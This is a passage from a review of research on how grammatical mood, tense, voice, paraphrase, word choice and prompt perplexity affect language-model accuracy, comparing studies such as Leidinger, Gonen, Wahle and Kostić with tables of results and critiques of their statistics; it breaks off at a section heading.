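Some of the smallest effects occur where the models could hardly do the task. On ARC-E, where guessing gives 25%, OPT 1.3b scored between 27.5% and 29.2% with every grammatical form. On RTE, where guessing gives 50%, it scored between 47.4% and 54.8%. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so its stable scores don't show that it is robust. OPT 1.3b's averages on BoolQ, which stayed between 59.1% and 62.7%, may not show robustness either, because about 62% of the questions have the answer *yes* and a model could get a similar score by always answering *yes*.

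On BoolQ, three of the five models did better with no instruction than with the average of any grammatical form.

| Model | No instruction | Best average of any form |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-IML 1.3b | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| OPT 30b | 68.0 | 63.7 |
| OPT-IML 30b | 72.0 | 67.1 |

A BoolQ item already contains a question and its possible answers, so "Could you answer the question" adds nothing the model needs. If the instruction is unnecessary, changing its grammar can only distract the model. The advantage may also be partly due to chance, because an accuracy of 68% on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

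On film reviews, by contrast, the instruction defines what *yes* and *no* mean. Without it, the prompt didn't specify whether *yes* meant a good review or a bad one, and OPT-IML 1.3b scored 12.8% on SST and 93.0% on IMDB. The model apparently used *yes* with opposite meanings on the two datasets.

LLaMA 30b's scores on SST may be noisy. The detailed results include the question "Does this movie review make people think this is a good movie" twice, once in the comparison of moods and once in a comparison of synonyms. LLaMA 30b scores 80.4% in the first and 66.4% in the second, while the other four models have identical scores in both. The cause is unclear, but this 14-point difference is larger than nearly all of the grammatical effects in the study. LLaMA 30b's smaller differences on SST are therefore weak evidence that grammar affects its answers.

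A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Leidinger and colleagues mark OPT-IML 30b's average accuracy on ARC-E as significantly lower when instructions are in the present tense (71.11%) than when they are in the future tense (71.19%). Even if the difference is real, it is about one answer in 1,250.

Still, the 23-point gap between statements and questions for OPT 1.3b is too big to be sampling error, and seven of the eight pairs differ by four points or more in the same direction. These results are better evidence that particular wordings can fail badly than that statements in general do.

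### Grammar compared with vocabulary

Leidinger and colleagues also replaced single words while keeping the grammar the same, and found that unusual words raised scores about as often as they lowered them. Changing *review* to *commentary* in the film questions lowered OPT 30b's average on SST from 80.8% to 64.3%, a drop about as large as the difference between *must* and *might*. But the same change raised OPT-IML 30b's average on IMDB from 88.8% to 93.1%, even though most of the film-review instructions in its training data contained the word *review*.

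Synonyms do more harm in the test questions than in the instructions. Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words in the questions consistently lowered accuracy across nearly all models and tasks, while changing the syntax had mixed effects and sometimes helped. A synonym in a science question may remove the technical term the answer depends on. When a word is replaced in an instruction such as "Do you find this movie review positive?", the rest of the prompt usually still makes the task clear. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) also alters the test items instead of the instructions, with small controlled changes that range from spelling to dialect and style. The two kinds of test measure different things, so a model could be robust in one and fragile in the other.

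### Paraphrased instructions for chat models

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, tested a much wider range of 120 tasks, including summarization, question answering and writing titles, with 200 examples of each. They used a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to paraphrase to rewrite every instruction in 26 ways. Two of these are directly relevant here. One changes a modal verb, and the other, called a diathesis alternation, includes switching between active and passive.

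Five chat models answered the prompts: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R+, and the 8B and 70B versions of LLaMA 3. This gave 120,000 responses for each type of paraphrase. Unlike Leidinger and colleagues' prompts, these contained three to six worked examples, which show the model what to do even if the instruction is unclear.

Wahle and colleagues scored every response with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a response matches the words and word order of a reference answer. In one example, LLaMA 3 8B had to write a short title for a cat food review, and the reference title was "Great Value".

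| Change to the instruction | The model's title | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| none | Good Value Cat Food | 0.33 |
| modal verb | Great Value Cat Food | 0.67 |
| active or passive (diathesis) | Positive | 0.00 |
| inflection of a word | Great Value | 1.00 |
| "identity" | Cats loved the food | 0.00 |

Changing the modal verb doubled the score, but the only difference in the new title is *Great* in place of *Good*, which matches the reference more closely without making the title better. The diathesis change did more harm, since the model output a verdict on the review instead of a title. "Identity", in the last row, should leave the wording unchanged, yet the title changed completely. Either the paraphrasing model altered the instruction, or the chat model's random choice of tokens produced a different title. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrasing model sometimes makes one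 type of change in place of another.

The main results combine several types of change, and the morphology group covers changes to modal verbs, to inflections such as singular and plural, and to word forms, such as *detect* to *detection*. Averaged over the five models, these changes raised scores in 22 of the 24 families of tasks, by 15.6% in sentiment analysis and 17.5% in judging whether one text follows from another. They lowered scores by about 5% in rewriting questions and in composing sentences. Wahle and colleagues suggest that stronger modals make instructions clearer, and give the example of changing *should* to *must* in an instruction to detect a sentence's sentiment. That *must* makes the instruction firmer without changing the correct answer, which is a different use from the one in "Must you find this movie review positive?"

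The syntax group, which contains the active–passive change and four others, raised scores in 11 task families and lowered them in 13. The largest gain was 9.4%, in working out what pronouns refer to, and the largest loss was 17.2%, in rewriting questions. This agrees only loosely with Leidinger and colleagues' finding that neither voice is better in general, because four of the five changes don't involve voice. The advantage of morphology is also uncertain, because by another average in the same paper, vocabulary (+1.26%) and syntax (+1.19%) brought the largest gains.

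The paper's most prominent figures are higher, with gains of 5.5% for LLaMA 3 8B and 13.4% for Gemma 7B. They measure what a user could gain by choosing a paraphrase well, because the calculation includes only paraphrases that beat the original instruction. In the cat-food example, nine of the 26 paraphrases scored higher than the original, two scored the same and 15 scored zero. The original scored 0.33 and the median of the nine is 0.67, so the example counts as a gain of about 0.33. But the average of all 26 is about 0.28, so a paraphrase picked at random would score lower than the original on average. Even if rewording had no real effect, random variation would make some paraphrases score higher, and this method would still show a gain.

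Only one of the examples illustrates mood. The statement "Your task is to generate a headline (title) for this article" scored 0.60, and the command "Generate a headline (title) for this article" scored 0.67. Wahle and colleagues classify the difference as leaving words out, not as a change of mood, and a single pair shows only that a shorter command can work at least as well as a statement.

### Leaving out small grammatical words

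A model's answers may also depend on whether the user writes standard English. In the master's thesis *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) tested this by rewriting 200 requests for film recommendations with patterns that occur in many varieties of English, such as leaving out *is* ("She happy") or doubling a negative ("I ain't want no help"). These rewrites don't change mood, voice or tense, but they are a cleaner test than changing most modal verbs because the request stays the same. Lacalamita applied seven such patterns in every possible combination, which gave 127 versions of each request, and sent them to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-7B.

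Lacalamita first measured how much the recommendations varied without any rephrasing, by giving each model every original request ten times with the setting that minimizes randomness. The lists of ten films still differed slightly, usually by less than one title. Their average rating on the film website IMDb typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 points on its ten-point scale. The two LLaMA 30b scores above need this kind of baseline, which makes small effects much easier to interpret.

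Grammar changed the average rating of the recommended films by no more than 0.03 points in any model, about as much as repeating the same request did. Only one of the 21 effects was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual threshold of 0.05. Typing errors had much larger effects. When Lacalamita added or removed spaces, the average rating of Llama 3.2's recommendations rose by 0.63 points, because the model tended to recommend famous, highly rated films.

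Two entirely different lists of films can have the same average rating, so Lacalamita also counted how many people had rated each film, as a measure of its popularity. All seven grammatical changes made Llama 3.2 recommend films that were more popular, with about 12% to 19% more ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, three of the seven significantly increased the number of ratings, by 3% to 5%, and for DeepSeek-7B none had a significant effect. A user would be unlikely to notice these differences.

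Lacalamita repeated the test with 1,411 questions about privacy, such as whether classmates may share a student's attendance record with a librarian. The models rated each case on a five-point scale from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable. Grammatical rewrites again barely changed the ratings, while typing errors and rewrites into other dialects made them more restrictive.

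## Do prompts that the model finds more probable work better?

The grammatical form that works best differs between models and tasks, so it would help to predict it without trying every wording. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model performs better with prompts that have lower perplexity. Their results mostly support this, though often weakly. Leidinger and colleagues, who varied the grammar of their prompts in a controlled way, found that lower perplexity went with lower accuracy as often as with higher accuracy.

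### The familiarity hypothesis

Gonen and colleagues reasoned that a model handles a wording better if its training text contained many similar wordings. They learned little from counting how often each prompt occurred, because only 9 of the 108 prompts for one task appeared word for word in OPT's training text. They used perplexity instead, because it is also low for prompts that only resemble common text.

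For each task, they started with 4 to 13 handwritten prompts, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back into English. This produced 94 to 178 prompts per task. In the classification tasks, each prompt came after the text to classify and before a list of the possible answers. They calculated the perplexity of this whole sequence, without adding the correct answer, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs.

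The strongest result came from AG News, where the model identifies the topic of a news article. OPT 175B was right 40.9% of the time with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was -0.81. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, and -1 would mean that lower perplexity always came with higher accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, the same model's rank correlation was +0.20, a weak tendency for less predictable prompts to do better.

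The study covered seven classification tasks and four models (three sizes of OPT and the multilingual Bloom 176B). Of the 28 rank correlations with accuracy, 22 were negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but the median was only about -0.2. Fourteen of the negative correlations and four of the positive ones were statistically significant, and three of those four were on IMDB.

On average, OPT 175B and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten most predictable (lowest-perplexity) prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. Perplexity therefore can't explain much of why a prompt works for one model and fails for another.

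Something other than familiarity may also explain part of the correlation. In a word-translation task, prompts such as *The word for "dog" in French is "* had lower perplexity and better results than prompts without quotation marks. The open quotation mark at the end signals that the translated word comes next, which could help regardless of how common the rest of the wording is. With OPT 175B, the correlations for this task were -0.44 or stronger across all prompts, but only -0.28 to -0.38 among the prompts with quotation marks.

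### Selecting prompts with SPELL

Gonen and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a method called SPELL, which ranks a pool of paraphrased prompts by perplexity and keeps the few with the lowest. It needs sample inputs but not their correct answers. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the average accuracy of the three lowest-perplexity prompts and that of the handwritten prompts.

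| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| News topics (Newspop) | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | +6.5 | -12.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Topics (DBpedia) | -5.7 | +1.0 |
| Emotions in tweets | -1.1 | +3.6 |
| Offensive tweets | -2.3 | +7.8 |
| Average | +1.8 | +2.3 |

Newspop accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the gain is less than half a point with OPT and about one point with Bloom. The method can also be unreliable for a single task. Bloom lost 12.5 points on AG News even though its rank correlation there was -0.44.

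The selected prompts beat the whole pool's average by a larger margin, about five points with OPT and six with Bloom, because the automatic paraphrases tended to be worse than the handwritten prompts. So part of SPELL's benefit comes from discarding weak paraphrases that its earlier steps produced. But weak paraphrases don't explain the whole correlation. When annotators removed unsuitable prompts for AG News, the rank correlation between perplexity and the correct answer's log-probability only weakened from -0.68 to -0.54.

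### No consistent direction when only the grammar changes

Leidinger and colleagues calculated the same kind of correlation for their handwritten prompts. A negative number supports the hypothesis.

| Dataset | LLaMA 30b | OPT 1.3b | OPT-IML 1.3b | OPT 30b | OPT-IML 30b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.11 | -0.02 |
| IMDB | -0.17 | -0.06 | -0.06 | -0.37 | 0.18 |
| BoolQ | -0.02 | -0.21 | -0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
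| ARC-E | 0.20 | -0.07 | -0.14 | -0.12 | 0.11 |
| RTE | 0.15 | 0.08 | -0.07 | -0.28 | 0.05 |
| CB | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.15 | -0.59 | -0.12 |

The 30 correlations are split evenly between positive and negative. Nine of the positive ones and six of the negative ones are statistically significant, so the mixed signs aren't just noise around zero. On CB, less predictable prompts did better with LLaMA 30b (+0.46) and worse with OPT 30b (-0.59), although both models received the same prompts.

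Both studies tested OPT 30b on IMDB. The rank correlation between prompt perplexity and accuracy was +0.22 for Gonen and colleagues, who generally support the hypothesis that more probable prompts work better, and -0.37 for Leidinger and colleagues, who generally reject it. Both correlations are statistically significant, and each goes against its study's general conclusion, so the result must depend on something in the set-up.

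### Why the two studies may disagree

Free paraphrases differ in vocabulary, punctuation and how precisely they describe the task. "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" is more predictable for the model than "What is this piece of news regarding?", but it also makes clear that the answer should be one of the listed labels. Parallel sets of prompts that differ only in mood or tense have fewer of these differences, so a correlation between probability and performance that depended on them would disappear.

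The studies also differ in their main measure of success. Gonen and colleagues relied mainly on the log-probability of the correct answer, which can rise without changing any of the model's answers. Perplexity's correlations with log-probability and with accuracy sometimes had opposite signs. For Bloom on CoLA, the Pearson correlation was +0.07 with log-probability and -0.25 with accuracy. The difference in measures can't explain the conflicting results for OPT 30b on IMDB, though, because both of those figures use accuracy.

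The layout may matter more. Gonen and colleagues put the instruction after the review and listed the dataset's labels as choices, while Leidinger and colleagues put it before the review and asked for *yes* or *no*. These are in effect different tasks. OPT 1.3b averaged 86.0% on IMDB with the first layout, and its averages with the second ranged from 58% to 81% across grammatical forms.

Both studies also included the review in the perplexity, so the wording of the instruction affects it less. Suppose a 10-token instruction follows a 250-token review, and a rewording adds 1 nat to the surprisal of each instruction token. The instruction becomes about 22,000 times less probable, and its own perplexity is 2.7 times as high. But the 10 extra nats average only 0.038 nats per token over all 260 tokens, so the perplexity of the whole prompt rises by about 4%. The same rewording would raise the prompt's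 perplexity by 22% if the instruction followed a 40-token news item.

If all instructions had the same length, dilution would shrink the differences between prompts without changing their order, and a rank correlation would hardly notice. With different lengths, the order can change. Let the review have $n$ tokens with an average surprisal of $r$, and the instruction $k$ tokens with an average of $s$. The average for the whole prompt is then

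$$r + \frac{k\,(s-r)}{n+k}$$

Because $n$ is much larger than $k$, the ranking depends mostly on $k(s-r)$. If the instruction is more predictable than the review, a longer instruction therefore lowers the perplexity more. Suppose the review averages $r = 3$ nats per token. A 10-token instruction at 2.0 nats per token gives a whole-prompt perplexity of 19.3. A 20-token instruction at 2.3 nats per token gives a lower perplexity, 19.1, even though its tokens are less predictable.

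The correlations that Leidinger and colleagues report for prompt length fit this explanation. In 26 of the 30 combinations, length and perplexity correlate with accuracy in opposite directions. For OPT 30b on IMDB, the correlation with accuracy is +0.54 for length and -0.37 for perplexity. Low-perplexity prompts may do better in that case because they tend to be longer.

An instruction placed before the review can also change how predictable the review is. For example, a prompt that mentions a film review makes words about films less surprising. If this lowered the review's surprisal by 0.04 nats per token, the total reduction over 250 tokens would be 10 nats, as large as the effect of the rewording in the example above.

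Scoring the relevant tokens separately would avoid these problems. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* does this for pairs of prompts that differ in a few marked words, measuring how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. The equivalent for an instruction would be to report its total and average surprisal separately from the review's.

### Lowering the perplexity on purpose

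A correlation doesn't show that making a prompt more predictable would improve it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* by changing the perplexity directly. Their method, MonoPara, writes a paraphrase one token at a time. At each step it combines two log-probabilities, one from a model told to paraphrase the original prompt and one from the model that will carry out the task, which is given only the paraphrase so far. The second log-probability favours wording that is predictable to the task model.

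The table gives the average accuracy for Mistral 7B on three of the seven tasks that Gonen and colleagues used, with perplexity in brackets.

| Prompts | CoLA | AG News | Newspop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task descriptions | 61.8 (15.7) | 67.7 (12.7) | 85.3 (12.6) |
| Ordinary paraphrases | 39.5 (78.0) | 71.6 (28.4) | 76.7 (49.4) |
| MonoPara | 64.0 (14.9) | 72.2 (10.1) | 89.0 (8.3) |
| SPELL | 43.4 (8.2) | 73.9 (16.0) | 81.1 (15.1) |

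MonoPara improved on the original prompts by 2 to 5 points, which is close to the variation between prompts of the same kind. On CoLA with another model, Starling 7B, the gain was 14 points. MonoPara's paraphrases were also closer in meaning to the originals than ordinary paraphrases were, according to an automatic similarity score, so some of its advantage over ordinary paraphrasing may come from keeping the task description intact.

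The SPELL prompts fit the hypothesis less well. On CoLA they had about half the perplexity of the original prompts but scored 18 points lower, and on AG News they had higher perplexity but scored 6 points higher. With Mistral, the prompts with lower perplexity were more accurate on only three of the seven tasks. The original prompts were full task descriptions, whereas SPELL's were mostly short questions, so the information in a prompt probably mattered more than its predictability.

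### Tests on later models

Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, compared perplexity with answer probability. They gave ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, yes-or-no questions about simple logical arguments, and measured the correct answer's share of the combined probability of *yes* and *no*. Higher perplexity went with a lower share in every model, but the correlation was only -0.09.

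The form of the argument mattered more. "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" is logically equivalent to "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". In Llama 3 70B, the correct answer's average share was 0.61 with the *or* form. With the *if* form, it was 0.77 when the next sentence confirmed the *if* clause, and 0.52 when the model had to infer what Jane was doing from a statement about John.

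Wang and Shi also replaced the content with invented words, as in "Neva is balaring a montery". Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but the answer probabilities hardly changed for many of the argument forms. The substitution is a useful control because it preserves the logic, although it changes vocabulary instead of grammar.

Other evidence for the hypothesis compares different questions, not rewordings of one question. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) reports that Qwen and Llama models solve low-perplexity maths problems more often than high-perplexity ones. Easy problems may tend to have more ordinary wording, so the result doesn't show that rewording a hard problem would make it easier.

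The probability of the correct answer appears to affect accuracy more than the probability of the prompt does. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that improbable inputs often had little or no effect on accuracy, while improbable outputs had a larger effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) found that output probability still affected the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. o1 decoded a simple cipher correctly 92% of the time when the hidden message was probable text and 47% when it was improbable.

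No study appears to have measured how perplexity correlates with accuracy on a current frontier model across prompts that differ only in grammar. Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the prompt's tokens, and companies often don't make these available.

### Length, word frequency and ambiguity

Prompt length predicts performance no better than perplexity does. Gonen and colleagues found only weak positive correlations between length and performance, almost none of them statistically significant. Leidinger and colleagues found that longer prompts helped OPT 30b on IMDB (+0.54) but hurt LLaMA 30b on RTE (-0.47).

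Leidinger and colleagues also tested whether common synonyms work better than rare ones, and whether words with fewer dictionary senses work better than ambiguous ones. They measured how common a word is by its count in a 14-billion-word collection of web text. On BoolQ and ARC-E, both correlations were close to zero. On IMDB, common words went with better results for OPT-IML 1.3b (+0.39) and worse results for OPT-IML 30b (-0.47), and so did ambiguous words (+0.53 and -0.35). For CB and RTE, the reported correlations for frequency and ambiguity are identical in all five models. Either one set is a copying error, or the calculation compared only two words and so can't separate frequency from ambiguity.

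Word frequency had a clearer effect when the test question itself was reworded. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite maths problems in more common and in rarer words, and kept only sets that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. With common words, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. On commonsense questions, the gain was about 2 points.

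The frequency score is the geometric mean of the frequencies of a sentence's words, which is the part of sentence probability that SLOR removes. It ignores word order, so it can't measure whether a construction is familiar. The rare-word versions of the maths problems were also harder to read, with a US school grade level of 6.4 compared with 4.4 on a standard readability formula. The result is good evidence for avoiding needlessly rare words in a maths problem, but it is little help in choosing between an active and a passive instruction.

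### Predicting accuracy from many features at once

A combination of features may predict performance even if no single one does. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues tested this in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), using a task from requirements engineering, the part of software development that specifies what a program must do. Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters classified 625 requirements as functional, such as checking a form, or non-functional, such as responding within two seconds. Each prompt defined both classes. A language model rewrote 100 pairs of definitions with instructions to lower, keep or raise each of 30 linguistic features, which gave 9,000 variants.

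The researchers then trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, to predict how well each variant would work from 124 linguistic features. It explained 42% of the variance in F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Grammatical relations between words alone explained 37.5%, and parts of speech alone explained 33.1%. Verb-inflection features, including tense and mood, explained only 2.4%, and variety of vocabulary explained almost nothing. Definitions with many noun compounds, long words and long lists joined by *and* tended to do worse.

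These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a new prompt. The researchers spread each type of edit evenly across the training and test sets, but they didn't keep all the variants of one original definition in the same set. Each original has 90 variants, so nearly every test variant had many variants of the same definition in the training set, and the forest could have learned which definitions work well instead of which grammar does. The noun compounds also carry content, since many name software qualities, such as "performance efficiency". Definitions are nearly always present-tense statements, so the weak result for verb inflection doesn't show that tense and mood are unimportant.

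Wahle reports that the gains from paraphrasing instructions remain after controlling for prompt length, vocabulary variety and closeness to the training data. This is further evidence against familiarity as the main explanation, although the gains include only paraphrases that worked better than the original instructions.

Testing features against chance is essential when there are few prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied prompts that ask language models to grade text. It tested whether six features of the prompts, including instruction syntax and length, explained how much different models agreed in their grades. None of the features did better than chance. Syntax accounted for 32% of the variance within families of prompts, but random groupings of five paraphrases accounted for 26% to 48% on average.

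## Are larger, newer and instruction-tuned models less sensitive?

Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their performance when a question is reworded, although raw scores can make them look more sensitive. Instruction tuning helps most on the tasks it covered. Newer models aren't consistently more stable than slightly older ones. The broadest evidence comes from Kostić and colleagues, who tested 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or 2025.

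### Syntax and synonyms on three benchmarks

Their software made eight kinds of syntactic change, including switching between active and passive, moving the question phrase, and switching between "gave him the book" and "gave the book to him". In a separate version of each test, a language model replaced words with synonyms.

MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics. The SQuAD sample has 1,000 questions, each answered by a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, and a language model marks the answers against medical guidelines.

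| Benchmark | Score | Average drop after syntactic changes | Average drop after synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | accuracy (%) | 1.64 | 7.72 |
| SQuAD | word overlap with the correct answer (F1, %) | 2.72 | 3.38 |
| AMEGA | points out of 50 | 0.54 | 1.25 |

On MMLU, a typical model answered about 260 fewer questions correctly after the syntactic changes. The drop was statistically significant for 19 of the 23 models, at 1.3 to 2.4 points. On AMEGA, the drop was significant for only five models, and five others improved slightly.

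Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar. This fits the earlier finding by Kauf and colleagues that substituting synonyms changed the ranking of sentence scores much more than switching to the passive did. But some of the MMLU drop comes from lost content. In the question about Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong options were also reworded, with "Expectancy-value" becoming "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might hesitate over these options too.

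On SQuAD, the rewriting model was told to leave the correct answer in the passage unchanged. The losses from synonym and syntactic changes differed by only 0.7 points there, compared with 6.1 on MMLU, and four of the five Gemma models lost more from the syntactic changes. Protecting the answer probably explains part of the difference from MMLU, but the tasks also differ because a model can look up a SQuAD answer in the passage.

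Synonyms can replace words throughout a question and its options, while the syntactic rules apply only to certain types of main clauses. Questions that no rule applied to presumably stayed unchanged, which would make the average effect of syntax look smaller.

A second comparison, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), found no advantage for syntax. It used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, with separate versions for changes in vocabulary and in syntax. Three annotators rated nearly all the paraphrases they checked as good or excellent.

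| Model | Original accuracy | Drop after vocabulary changes | Drop after syntactic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Carefully chosen synonyms therefore don't have to reduce accuracy much, and the large gap on MMLU may be due more to the replacements than to how models process vocabulary.

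GPT-5's drop after paraphrasing is harder to interpret and may have little to do with grammar, because many different changes lowered its score by about four points or more. Its score fell 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, and 4.0 when the prompt gave it a persona. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.2 and 1.0 points from the same changes.

### Effects on model rankings

Rewording the questions in MMLU barely changes how models rank, so people can still largely use the test to choose between models even if their scores fall. Kendall's tau between the original and reworded rankings was 0.99 for changes in syntax and 0.98 for synonyms, so at most three of the 253 pairs of models swapped places.

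Rankings were less stable on the other benchmarks. Tau was 0.87 for syntax on both SQuAD and AMEGA, so about 16 pairs swapped order. For synonyms, it was 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. Kostić and colleagues required the lower end of the confidence interval to pass their thresholds, so the syntactic rankings on both benchmarks failed even the test for moderate agreement.

Some of the models that swapped ranks had very similar scores. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th place to 9th after the syntactic changes on SQuAD, but it was one of seven models with original scores between 93.4 and 94.1 on a measure of how close an answer is in meaning to the correct one. A shift of half a point can move a model several places in such a group, so the change in rank is little help in choosing a model.

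### Larger models have more accuracy to lose

On MMLU, larger models lost more points. The correlation between the drop and the logarithm of model size was 0.84 for synonyms and 0.72 for syntax. Larger models lost less on SQuAD, where the correlations were -0.47 and -0.79, and on AMEGA, where the correlation for synonyms was -0.67. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task and that larger models can be more fragile.

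A simpler explanation for the MMLU result is that the two small models that look robust could hardly do the test. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so no rewording could lower its score much. Synonyms lowered it by only 0.9 points. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3%, worse than guessing, perhaps because it often failed to reply with one of the options. Its score rose slightly after both kinds of rewriting.

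A fairer measure is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that it loses. If a rewording makes a model guess on a fifth of the questions it previously answered without guessing, the model loses a fifth of the difference between its original accuracy and the 25% expected from guessing, whatever that accuracy was.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop, synonyms | Drop, syntax | Share lost, synonyms | Share lost, syntax |
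|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 21% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 16% | 3% |

By this measure, larger models are more robust. Across the 15 open-weight models that scored clearly above chance, the share lost correlates at about -0.7 with the logarithm of model size, for both synonym and syntax changes. The MMLU results are then consistent with those from the other two benchmarks, where guessing earns almost nothing and small models' scores can still drop. On AMEGA, for example, synonyms lowered Gemma 3 270M's score of 15.7 by 4.0 points and Qwen3 235B's score of 37.3 by only 0.3.

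The advantage of larger models is moderate. Qwen3 235B has 235 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B, but its proportional loss from synonyms was only about a fifth smaller. If some synonyms removed information from the questions, no model could avoid that part of the loss.

Other evidence also mostly suggests that larger models are less sensitive. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Qwen3's score by 1.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 0.6 at 8 billion and 0.5 at 32 billion. Huang and colleagues reworded political statements and found lower flip rates in the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

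Chatterjee and colleagues, who measured sensitivity with their POSIX index, found that larger models were not reliably less sensitive. With paraphrased prompts, the effect of size differed between model families. Llama 2 was less sensitive at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion in all four comparisons (the base and chat versions, each on MMLU and on open-ended requests). For the base model on MMLU, the index fell from 0.160 to 0.093. OLMo's index rose from 0.102 at 1 billion parameters to 0.189 at 7 billion. When the prompt's layout changed instead of its wording, the larger Llama 2 models were slightly more sensitive on MMLU.

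### Instruction tuning works best on familiar tasks

Leidinger and colleagues tested OPT and its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML, at two sizes. The table shows the spread in accuracy across the seven modal verbs, in percentage points, calculated from each verb's average.

| Dataset | OPT 1.3b | OPT-IML 1.3b | OPT 30b | OPT-IML 30b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 8.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
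| BoolQ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ARC-E | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| RTE | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| CB | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Instruction tuning reduced the spread on all six datasets for the larger model. For the smaller one, it reduced the spread only on SST and IMDB, which OPT-IML was trained on, and the spread rose slightly on the other four. The small base model was close to guessing on ARC-E and RTE, so its low spreads there are weak evidence of low sensitivity.

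A model can still be sensitive to changes in grammar on a dataset it was trained on. On IMDB, the spread between the three moods was 3.0 points for OPT 30b but 18.6 for OPT-IML 30b, because the tuned model did much worse with prompts phrased as statements. It may have learned from its training to respond only to the usual forms of an instruction.

Size alone did not consistently make these models less sensitive either. Leidinger and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst individual wordings at both model sizes. The gap narrowed with size only on RTE, was stable on three datasets, and widened on IMDB and CB, in one case from 5 to 12 points.

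Chat models looked more sensitive than their base versions in POSIX, especially on open-ended requests such as explaining how to store fresh berries.

| Model family | Multiple choice: base | Multiple choice: chat | Open-ended: base | Open-ended: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.249 | 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.242 | 0.296 |
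| OLMo 7B | 0.189 | 0.831 | 0.281 | 0.633 |

These values are for paraphrases, and the only improvement was Llama 2's on multiple choice. But the index also rises when a model gives the same advice in different words, especially if the model puts most of its probability on one wording of a reply, as a chat model may. A base model that spreads its probability over many replies can have a lower index even if its advice varies more.

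The chat models had also been trained on human preferences, so Chatterjee and colleagues made versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with only instruction tuning. They tuned them on FLAN, a large collection of tasks with many multiple-choice questions and prompt layouts. On MMLU, this reduced Llama 2's sensitivity to layout from 1.12 to 0.23 but left its sensitivity to paraphrases almost unchanged, at 0.163. As with OPT-IML, the model became more robust to the kind of variation in its training data.

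On open-ended requests, the FLAN version of Llama 2 scored 0.267 for paraphrases, close to the base model's 0.252 and far below the chat model's 0.660. So instruction tuning by itself doesn't explain the chat model's high score. The cause must be the chat model's different training data, its later training on preferences, or both.

### One worked example helps

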